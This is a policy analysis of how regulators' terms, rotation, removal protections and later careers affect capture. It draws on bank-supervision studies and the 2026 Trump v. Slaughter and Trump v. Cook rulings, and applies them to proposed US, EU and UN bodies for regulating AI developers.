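State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the effect of a crackdown on the local economy. They were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study attributes the gap largely to these factors rather than to personal ties, and it found no support for the idea that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. If these are the main reasons, replacing supervisors more often would change little, because their successors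 would face the same local economy with the same budget.

Alternation also had drawbacks. Before it began in the mid-1990s, both supervisors examined the banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating was considerably more lenient overall than having the tougher supervisor there each time. Banks also knew when the federal examiners were due and tidied up their accounts somewhat beforehand. A frontier developer could do the same if it knew when a stricter official would take over its case.

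The study also makes it harder to judge supervisors by banks' bad loans. Banks reported more bad loans when the tougher federal supervisors were in charge, probably because the examiners made them admit to losses. A captured supervisor who let banks hide their losses could therefore look better on this measure than an honest one. Fraccaroli and colleagues' 2020 results are somewhat reassuring, because after reforms banks' returns also became less volatile and banks lent less, as one would expect under stricter supervision. An AI regulator would have a similar problem with reported incidents, which might rise because developers had become more careless or because the regulator had become better at finding incidents.

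### Rotating the staff who supervise banks

Limits on board members' terms do not apply to staff. The nearest equivalent is rotation, which assigns an official to supervise a different company after a set number of years. Rotation ends the official's relationship with the first company, but unlike a term limit, it lets the official keep their job and the agency keep their general expertise.

In November 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FDIC for not rotating some of its case managers, who could stay with one large bank indefinitely. Case managers coordinate a bank's supervision and have a say in important decisions, though they do not always work on site. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotated staff in similar posts every five years. The FDIC did rotate lead examiners at large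 banks, and at small banks it did not let the same person lead more than two examinations in a row.

The GAO warned that case managers who stay with a bank for a long time "risk developing close relationships with institution management". Examiners told the GAO about informal meetings between case managers and banks that may have been inappropriate, and about managers who overruled their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support for the decision. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reported that in 2026 the GAO reminded the FDIC's chair that its recommendation was still outstanding.

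The examiners' accounts make the danger plausible, but the reported findings do not compare decisions by long-serving and newly assigned case managers. Long acquaintance may not have caused the overruling, since a newly assigned manager might also overrule an examiner. The Federal Reserve's five-year rule did not guarantee good supervision either, since the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure in 2023 helped prompt the GAO's review.

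Rotation could help even if familiarity has no effect, because some officials are stricter than others. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's finances and its previous rating, then measured how far the examiner's rating differed from the prediction. An examiner who had been a full grade tougher than predicted at other companies was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the next one. Some of the difference between examiners therefore persists, although a quarter of a grade would not usually change a rating.

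When a rating did change, it had real effects. Afterwards, companies rated one grade worse than predicted had 5.9% fewer assets and held more capital. Those rated unexpectedly well had more bad loans, an increase of 0.1 percentage points on an average of 1.3%.

Rotation would spread these differences across banks. Suppose that half of all case managers are lenient and that assignments are random. Without rotation, half of all banks would have a lenient case manager for 15 years. If case managers changed every five years, only one bank in eight would have lenient ones for all 15. Rotation would not make supervision stricter on average, and fewer banks would have a strict case manager throughout. It would still be worthwhile if the worst outcomes, such as a bank failure or a serious AI accident, tend to follow long periods of lenient supervision.

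Rotation cannot correct a shift in strictness that all examiners share. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners were on average 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted during the financial crisis and 0.08 grades stricter in 2014, and that they became more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. A bank that changed examiners in a lenient period would probably have got another lenient one.

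Moving staff around also has a drawback, because knowledge of a particular bank takes time to acquire. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings differed more from the prediction when examiners worked on site or were based within 50 miles. They take this as a sign that such examiners learn things that are not in the accounts. But their measure counts unexpectedly lenient and unexpectedly harsh ratings alike, so nearby examiners who did favours for local bankers would produce the same pattern. Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, whose study they cite, provide better evidence. They found that banks took more risks after supervisors closed nearby offices. Being physically close to a bank seems to improve supervision on the whole, but whether long acquaintance does too is still unknown.

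### Later careers of bank and insurance regulators

In 2014 David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi published a study of how people move between bank regulatory agencies and private companies, using the public CVs of about 35,000 current and former regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was booming, and the most educated tended to stay for the shortest time.

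Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left their jobs when enforcement was heavy, and even more people joined. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should leave when enforcement is light. The finding fits the view that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when regulators are enforcing them. However, the data are totals for whole states, so a few senior officials could have done favours for future employers without changing the totals.

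Research on agency heads is less reassuring. Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that 38% of US state insurance commissioners, who head the agencies that regulate insurers, joined the insurance industry after leaving office. Those who did had been more lenient towards insurers while in office. The results may differ because most of the bank regulators were staff whose decisions others could review, while a commissioner can often decide how an entire agency treats a company. Members of an AI board would be more like the commissioners in that respect.

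## How long US federal commissioners serve and who can remove them

The Federal Reserve Board's fourteen-year terms are the longest of any US regulator, but at least half of the members who had left by early 2022 served five years or less. Rules about terms have less effect when members leave early. Members can resign, and since June 2026 a president can probably dismiss most federal commissioners without giving a reason.

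### Terms on paper and time in office

Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, traced 684 people who served on eleven federal commissions between 1914 and early 2022. The commissioners served 5.3 years on average, with a median of four. Federal Reserve members averaged 6.6 years. SEC members, who have five-year terms, averaged 4.1 years, the shortest of the eleven. Feinstein and Zaring think this is because securities lawyers can earn so much in private practice.

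Some members outlast their terms. At the Federal Election Commission, where the term is six years, members served an average of 7.7 years but a median of five, so a minority must have stayed for a very long time. FCC members averaged 5.9 years, but their term was seven years for much of the period and is now five.

Average service can be short without most members resigning, because on many boards someone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. Suppose the first holder of each seat on a board with fourteen-year terms resigns after seven years, and a successor serves the other seven. Average service is then half the legal term, though only half of the members resigned. Feinstein and Zaring counted years in office, so their averages do not separate people who quit from people who finished a predecessor's term.

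Counts of early departures suggest that part-terms explain much of the gap. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) covers 116 terms at seven federal boards between 2002 and 2023 and reports that only 22 (19%) ended early. It counts no early departures in 17 terms at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Yet members of that board averaged only 4.5 years of a five-year term in Feinstein and Zaring's longer data.

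### Staggering with actual service

The share of seats that a president fills depends on how long members actually stay, which may differ from the legal term. On a board with *N* seats that are never vacant, where members serve *S* years on average, a president in office for *P* years appoints about *NP*/*S* new members. The table compares this estimate with one that assumes everyone serves a full term, for a four-year presidency, using Feinstein and Zaring's averages and the present number of seats.

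| Board | Seats | Legal term | Average service | New members if all serve full terms | New members at average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 6.6 years | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 5.4 years | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 5 | 7 years | 5.6 years | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Federal Communications Commission | 5 | 5 years | 5.9 years | 4.0 | 3.4 |
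| National Labor Relations Board | 5 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 | 5 years | 4.1 years | 4.0 | 4.9 |

A president can expect to make about four appointments to the Federal Reserve Board in a single term, a majority of its seven seats, rather than the two they would make if members served their full fourteen-year terms. The real number is probably somewhat lower because seats sometimes stand empty. Feinstein and Zaring's data include 93 people who left the Board over about 108 years, or 3.4 every four years. Even at that rate, fourteen-year terms lose most of the extra protection they are meant to provide against a one-term president.

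Some FCC commissioners win reappointment, so the commission gets fewer new members than the legal length of a term implies. Reappointment also gives presidents a different kind of influence over commissioners.

These averages do not show when in a presidency vacancies will come, which members partly control. Feinstein and Zaring cite research by Neal Devins and David Lewis, who found that after a new president took office, commissioners from the president's party left an average of eleven months before their terms ended, and those from the other party only four and a half months before. Opposition members may be staying on to delay the president's majority. Both figures are small, which is another sign that early resignation is only part of the reason for short service.

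### Why ordinary members may be leaving sooner

Commissioners other than the chair served an average of 6.0 years if they joined in the 1980s, 5.1 years if they joined in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Chairs averaged 5.5 years in both 1980–1999 and 2000–2019.

The figure for the 2010s is probably too low. Feinstein and Zaring left out people still in office in early 2022, so a member who joined in 2018 was counted only if they left within about four years. This affects the earlier decades much less, and the fall from 6.0 to 4.8 years looks real. But the trend is loose, as the year ordinary members joined explains only about 2% of the variation in how long they stayed. Service has been getting shorter at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since the 1930s, but slightly longer at the FCC since the 1980s.

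Feinstein and Zaring suspect that ordinary members leave because the job has become less rewarding. Reorganisations in the 1950s and early 1960s gave chairs control of staff, budgets and the voting agenda, so a chair can keep a proposal from a vote even if most members support it. One FCC chair barred civil servants from speaking to the other commissioners without permission. After a 1976 law opened commissioners' meetings to the public, chairs had another reason to consult staff instead of colleagues, because they could still meet staff in private. Commissions have also become more partisan, partly because more of their members are former aides to members of Congress.

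They did not test either explanation, and the timing fits the first one poorly. Chairs gained many of their powers more than thirty years before the sharpest drop in length of service, which began around 1995. The FCC fits neither explanation well, because its members have not been leaving sooner even though it has had an overbearing chair and bitter partisan disputes.

The consequences that Feinstein and Zaring describe are mostly inferences too. They expect inexperienced members to rely more on staff and lobbyists, as researchers have found among state legislators who face term limits. If the same happens on commissions, it is a drawback of capped tenure as well as of early resignation. They also expect more former commissioners to become lobbyists, though each would have less knowledge and fewer contacts to sell.

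Members who plan to leave soon may also prefer to bring cases against individual companies rather than write general rules. A rule takes nearly a year to complete at the SEC and nearly two at the FCC, so these members may leave before it is finished. A settlement with one company is quicker and brings good publicity, but it leaves other companies less sure of what the law requires.

Feinstein and Zaring would try to keep members longer by letting them supervise particular offices, put proposals on the agenda, and earn more responsibility and pay as they gain seniority. Some of the pay would depend on completing a set period of service. Congress could also start the two-year lobbying ban at the end of the legal term instead of when a member leaves. Someone who left a five-year term after three years would then have to wait four years to lobby. Senators could ask nominees to promise under oath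 to serve the whole term.

Feinstein and Zaring do not test whether these measures would work. Deferred pay has also become riskier since they wrote. If a president can dismiss a member just before the payment is due, the member has one more reason not to annoy the president. Congress could avoid this by paying dismissed members in full.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, the main legal support for independent commissions was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair competition and consumer deception. The FTC's five members serve seven-year terms. The 1914 law that created it allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted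 someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. Humphrey sued but died before the case ended. The Supreme Court ruled for his estate, holding that Congress could restrict the removal of FTC commissioners because their duties were partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive.

In a 2026 opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited a historian's account of Humphrey's close connections with lumber companies in the north-west that the FTC had investigated not long before he joined it. The protection the Court upheld would therefore have kept a commissioner with industry ties in office against the wishes of a newly elected president.

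In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, citing his administration's priorities rather than neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and ended FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause.

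Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president. He reasoned that officials who carry out the laws are using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Otherwise, in his view, voters could not hold the president responsible for those officials' actions. Roberts relied on the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads, and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and Roberts counted all of this as executive work.

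Roberts also doubted that independence takes politics out of regulation. He argued that an agency protected from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. If he is right, for-cause protection may give companies a reason to lobby legislators instead of the president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no general rule about dismissals. Congress had been creating commissions whose members were protected from dismissal at will since 1887, and presidents had signed the laws. Congress had also given these commissions broad powers on the understanding that they would have some independence from the president. She thought this independence was meant to stop presidents from using regulators to punish enemies and favour allies.

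Sotomayor also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from removal. A president can avoid a limit on each party's seats by dismissing the other party's members, and can end a seven-year term early. Dismissing everyone but the chair would leave one person in charge of the commission. The 2025 dismissals left only Republicans at the FTC, and three of the agency's five seats were empty when the Court ruled.

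The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies are probably unenforceable. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, civil servants, or officials below the top level. The last two groups would include many of the people doing an AI regulator's technical work.

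The majority also declined to define the limits of executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may simply help Congress legislate. A body that only studied AI systems and reported to Congress might therefore be allowed to have members protected from at-will removal, but a board that could license or fine developers probably would not.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

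On the same day, the Supreme Court kept for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve Board in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a member whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a board member before. The Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, based the exception on history. The national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control, and he saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. He was concerned that politicians might manipulate monetary policy, not that banks might win over their supervisors. The members who oversee bank supervision benefit from the exception because they sit on the same board. An AI regulator has no comparable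 history to rely on.

The decision also partly defines "for cause". The reason for a dismissal must show that the member is unfit for the post, and a president's wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. Before deciding, the president must explain the evidence, give the member a way to respond, and set a deadline for the response. A president who wanted to remove a strict supervisor as a favour to a bank would therefore have to produce a charge that a court could examine.

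The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would justify removing her, and it put off fully defining "cause". Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that this leaves room for further attempts at removal. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the protection. The other three dissenters objected, among other things, to settling such large questions so early in the case.

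### A board that lost its protection in 2010

The justices on both sides of *Slaughter* assumed that protection from dismissal changes how officials behave, but few researchers have tested this. Jones and colleagues tested it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms and can serve no more than two. The SEC appoints them and could dismiss them only for good cause until 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down that protection but left the rules about terms in place.

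Jones and colleagues compared early departures from the accounting board with those from seven boards that kept their protection from removal. They used the change at the other boards to estimate what would have happened at the accounting board without the 2010 ruling. They found no effect for the first eight years. From June 2018 to March 2023, the risk of an early departure was 373% higher than that estimate. In 2021 the SEC dismissed the board's chair, William Duhnke. Two SEC commissioners criticised how their colleagues had done it, but accepted that the ruling gave the SEC the power to do so.

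Jones and colleagues think politics explains the delay. Board members did not need legal protection as long as both parties wanted to leave the board alone, and they had already lost it by the time the parties came to disagree about the board. This explanation is plausible but rests on very few events. Nine of the 25 terms at the accounting board ended early, seven of them after the ruling. Because the evidence comes from only one board and the delay was so long, something else that changed around 2018 could be responsible.

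The study counts resignations and dismissals together and does not cover the board's decisions. If the estimate is right, staggered and capped terms did not keep members in office once the legal protection was gone. Departures alone cannot show whether auditors then got easier treatment.

Devins and Lewis came closer to studying behaviour by surveying the leaders of federal agencies. Jones and colleagues report that Devins and Lewis found independent agencies were not especially expert, influential or independent compared with agencies under the president's direct control. But the two kinds of agency do different work, so the survey cannot show what would happen to an agency that gained or lost protection.

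### What a fixed term still does

On most federal commissions, a term now limits how long a member can serve but does not guarantee that they will serve that long. Roberts pointed to a similar proposal from 1789 by James Madison, then a member of Congress, who wanted the Comptroller of the Treasury to serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Madison noted that the Comptroller would depend on the president, who could remove him, and on the Senate, whose consent he would need for another term. Members can serve longer than one term where they can win reappointment or stay on after their terms expire.

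Many agencies already had fixed terms without explicit for-cause protection. Datla and Revesz, cited by Feinstein and Zaring, counted 23 agencies with both and another 33 with only fixed terms. *Statutory Characteristics of Multi-Member Bodies with Fixed Terms*, a table that draws on a sourcebook by Jennifer Selin and David Lewis, shows how Congress has mixed these features. The SEC has staggered terms and a limit on each party's seats but no explicit for-cause protection, while the Chemical Safety Board has explicit protection but no explicit staggering. The SEC's lack of explicit protection used to matter less than it seems, because courts had treated its members as protected anyway.

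Without for-cause protection, a ban on reappointment does less to free members from political pressure, because they can still fear losing their first term.

The president's power to remove commissioners could also weaken capture. A new president who finds a board full of industry allies can remove them at once instead of waiting years for their terms to expire. If the next president can dismiss a commissioner, companies also have less to gain from the lasting bargains in Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's model and more reason to focus on winning over the president.

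Staggered terms still spread out scheduled vacancies, but they no longer limit how fast a president can remove a majority of commissioners. How fast the president can replace them depends on the Senate.

### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over commissions without restricting dismissals. Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must take part before the commission can act. It could also require more than a simple majority for some decisions, use the Senate's power over appointments, or add procedural steps. These measures limit what the remaining members can do after a dismissal, but would not keep a particular member in office.

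A quorum of three on a five-member board would stop a president from running it through one or two loyal members. It would also give the Senate more influence, because the Senate could keep the board below its quorum by refusing to confirm nominees. But a president who wants less regulation could use the quorum rule to stop the board from acting, by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, lost its quorum after President Trump dismissed two of its members.

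Whether companies benefit when a board lacks a quorum depends on what the law lets them do without its approval. If developers can release an AI model unless the board objects, the board cannot stop them. If they need approval first, the lack of a quorum delays their products, which gives developers a reason to press for new appointments.

Supermajority rules can protect the minority party's influence. If no more than three of five members can belong to one party, requiring four votes means at least one member from outside the majority party must agree. The law would have to specify four votes, not a share of the members in office, or a president could meet the requirement by dismissing opponents. But requiring four votes also makes regulation easier to block, because a company that opposes a new safety rule would need two members on its side instead of three. To obtain an exemption, the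 company would need four members instead of three, so Congress could require four votes only for decisions that relax the rules.

Senate consent affects who joins a commission but not how long they stay. Between 1981 and 2014, about 31% of nominations to independent commissions failed, compared with 19% for cabinet officials, according to figures that Feinstein and Zaring cite. A president might hesitate to dismiss someone for fear of a long vacancy, but Jones and colleagues found little sign of this in their data. Of the 31 early departures they recorded, 26 came when the president's party did not control the Senate. However, they did not separate dismissals from resignations, and many of these members may have resigned.

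Whoever the commissioners are, federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and justify the final version, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks an adequate explanation. These constraints make it harder for a president to order a sudden favour for a company, and easier for others to notice one. They are also part of why a rule takes a year or two at the SEC or the FCC, and they give companies with large legal teams more opportunities to delay rules they dislike.

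Congress could also take back some of the powers it has given to commissions. Gorsuch warned that this would be difficult, because a president would probably veto a law that reduced presidential authority, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override it. When creating a new regulator, however, Congress can decide how much power to give the board already knowing that the president will be able to dismiss its members.

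The rulings in *Slaughter* and *Cook* concern the president's powers under the US Constitution, so they do not bind states or other countries. State constitutions determine whether a governor can dismiss a utility commissioner at will, and Montana could still adopt the for-cause rule in its 2026 draft bill if its constitution allows it. The rulings also do not affect the protections at the European Central Bank. A state or foreign AI regulator could therefore still have both staggered, non-renewable terms and protection from dismissal. Congress probably can no longer give that protection to members of a federal AI board with powers like the FTC's.

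## What proposals for AI regulators say about terms

Most AI laws proposed in the United States in 2026 would assign regulation to a single director, a cabinet department or an existing agency rather than a board, so there would be no board terms to stagger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the clearest call for a board, but he does not specify how long its members would serve.

### Sunstein's five-member commission

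In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a board of about five members with a chair. He prefers a board to a single head because a board deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission would write rules, investigate, demand reports from AI companies and impose civil penalties. He is undecided whether the commission should also license AI systems and whether AI companies should fund the commission.

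Sunstein thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. He suggests that the president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. The promise would be unenforceable, but he thinks it could still be important.

The accounting oversight board gives this idea some support, since early departures there did not rise for eight years after its members lost their legal protection. A promise might hold as long as neither party had much reason to interfere. It would be weakest when a company with allies in the White House strongly wanted a member removed, and it would not bind the next president.

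Sunstein does not discuss term length, staggering, reappointment, members' ties to industry or their later jobs. He calls his notes preliminary and incomplete, so these omissions are probably not deliberate. But a president's promise not to remove members means little until the law says when their terms end. Without fixed terms, a president who kept the promise would let members stay for life. Under staggered five-year terms like the FCC's, a president could keep it and still fill four of the five seats in four years.

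Funding by AI companies could also affect the commission's independence. A levy fixed by statute would make the commission less dependent on Congress's annual budget. But if companies could negotiate the amount, or avoid the levy by moving their work abroad, they would gain influence over the commission that no rule about terms would reduce.

### Directors and departments

In June 2026 the US representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, in charge of federal AI safety rules. CAISI would have one director, appointed by the secretary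 of commerce. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Trahan's office, mentions no term, reappointment limit or removal rule for the director.

Private companies would do much of the checking. Each developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire at least one "independent verification organization", licensed by CAISI, to audit its compliance and assess whether its safety plans were good enough. CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence if it seriously failed to remain independent.

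A verifier would be in much the same position as a commissioner hoping for a second term, except that the regulated company would decide whether to keep it. A developer that can replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one does not need to lobby a president or a governor. Verifiers would also be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, so they would have less reason to audit carefully. The threat of losing their licence would discourage leniency, but only if CAISI can tell a lenient audit from a good one.

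The nearest equivalent to a non-renewable term would be a limit on how long a verifier could work for the same developer. In financial auditing, US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years, and EU law generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten. The summary of the Obernolte-Trahan draft mentions no such limit for AI verifiers. Developers would still choose the next verifier under a limit like this, so it would probably help more if CAISI assigned the verifiers.

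State attorneys general would provide a further check, since they could choose to receive the verifiers' reports and could enforce the law alongside the federal government. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) explains that this keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". A developer that had won over the CAISI director would still face attorneys general who were independent of the director. Fraccaroli's finding about countries with two bank supervisors loosely supports this arrangement, although it was significant only where corruption was high.

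Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which also relies on the Commerce Department and outside evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition would bar a developer from paying only for a good report, but by itself it would not stop the developer from hiring a different evaluator the next time.

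Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Whatever the draft's merits, a regulated company was helping to write the law that would govern it, and Stigler thought capture usually begins that way.

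Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. An evaluator who works inside one company for years would have something close to the long relationship that worried Tirole, so rotation would matter more for evaluators than for board members who meet developers at hearings.

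The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A cabinet department normally has one secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes an advisory board of AI experts who would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. It does not give the board's size, its members' terms or any rule about their ties to developers. The department could presumably ignore the board's advice, so a developer would gain more from winning over the secretary.

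Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would need the new department's approval before releasing an advanced system to the public. Work on such systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and developers would have a strong reason to press for quick appointments of people they liked.

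The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own description, today's leading models already have some of these traits. If so, whoever interpreted the traits would decide whether the largest developers could stay in business, which would make the regulator an unusually valuable target for capture. The bill would probably give that power largely to one appointee.

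Other proposals also build on existing agencies. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, set standards for frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the framework has no legislative text yet and leaves enforcement for later. The article does not mention a commission. A proposal from Senator Blackburn's office would set up a programme inside the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI.

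A bill published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would give the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, and would let NIST's director select "one or more" of its members. Unless another clause caps the board's size, an official who disliked its majority could add enough members to outvote it. Staggered terms would not prevent this, because they control when seats fall vacant without limiting the number of seats.

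Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a temporary commission to advise Congress on how to regulate AI. It would issue its first report after six months, so its members would hardly need terms. Members would include AI developers, legislators, former officials, public interest representatives and independent experts. Baird wants the knowledge of the people closest to the technology, but this means developers would help design their own regulator, including any rules it had about terms.

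### Two earlier proposals with boards

Proposals from before 2026 focused more on who would sit on a board and for how long. In 2022 Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill for a Federal Digital Platform Commission to oversee large online platforms, and in 2023 he revised it to cover AI-generated content more clearly. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have given the commission five members with five-year terms, much like the FCC.

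California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside a state agency. The governor would have appointed five members, with state senate confirmation, and the leaders of the two legislative houses would have appointed the other four. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them.

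The board's members would have had no fixed term. They could have served for up to eight years in a row, but whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at any time. The cap would have stopped a member from building a relationship with a developer over decades, but a governor could still have replaced five of the nine members in a single day, perhaps at a developer's request.

Under SB 1047, members also could not have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, either when they were appointed or while they served. Yet the bill reserved one seat for somebody from the AI industry and another for somebody from the open-source community, which develops models that anyone can download. Someone from industry could qualify by selling their shares and leaving their job, but they would keep their friends and professional outlook, and might want to go back.

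The table compares the board in SB 1047 with the leadership in three of the 2026 proposals. For the Obernolte-Trahan and Sanders-Casar proposals, "none mentioned" means that the sponsors' summaries mention none.

| Proposed body | Leadership | Term and staggering | Reappointment | Removal | Industry ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Regulatory Commission (Sunstein) | About five members and a chair | None mentioned | None mentioned | For cause, by presidential promise only | None mentioned |
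| CAISI (Obernolte-Trahan) | One director | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Rules for verifiers, none mentioned for the director |
| Department of AI (Sanders-Casar) | Cabinet department with an advisory board | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047) | Nine members | No fixed term | Up to eight consecutive years | At will, by whoever appointed the member | No financial interest in regulated companies |

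Neither Sunstein nor the sponsors' summaries mention a cooling-off period for the people in charge. General federal limits on officials' later jobs, such as the one-year ban on contacting a former agency, might still cover them.

### Advisory bodies in the EU and the UN

Outside the United States, term limits are common among bodies that advise on AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set up several such bodies, including the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates national authorities and advises the European Commission. Each member state sends a representative to the board for a three-year term, renewable once. The Act also creates an advisory forum, with seats for industry, whose members serve two-year terms that can be extended by up to four years.

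A separate scientific panel of up to 60 experts can warn the Commission that a model may pose a systemic risk. Its members serve renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, which is stricter than SB 1047's rule about financial interests. Two years gives a developer little time to win a member's trust, but it also means that members soon come up for renewal. Because the Commission chooses the experts, those who want to stay have more reason to please it than to please a developer.

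None of these bodies can fine a developer. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, whose head is a Commission official, not a board member. The Act requires national authorities to be independent and impartial but sets no minimum term, unlike the EU's rules for telecommunications and electricity regulators. The EU has therefore limited its advisers' tenure more carefully than that of the officials who make enforcement decisions, although a developer has more to gain from influencing the officials.

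The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed all 40 together, so their terms end together. That matters less for a panel that writes scientific assessments than it would for a regulator, and the employer limit probably does more than staggered terms would to prevent a company from dominating the panel.

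### The nuclear comparison

Representative Ro Khanna called in June 2026 for an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, and Sunstein opens his own proposal by citing it. The NRC has the classic design of a federal board, with five members who serve five-year terms, one ending each year, and can be reappointed. No more than three can belong to the same party. The law lets the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed a Democratic member, Christopher Hanson, four years before his term was due to end.

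Critics of a dedicated AI commission object mainly that it would be too slow. Trahan's office makes a version of this argument for private verifiers, which it calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The NRC, for example, took nearly four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from the application in March 2008 to approval in February 2012. A review that long would outlast several generations of AI models, and the regulator could approve a system that was already obsolete.

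The NRC is slow largely because nobody can build a reactor without its approval, which requires a long technical review by its staff. A single director with the same duty would need the same review as the five commissioners do. The Environmental Protection Agency, Sunstein's example of an agency with one head, also takes years to write major rules. Delay is therefore a stronger objection to licensing than to a board.

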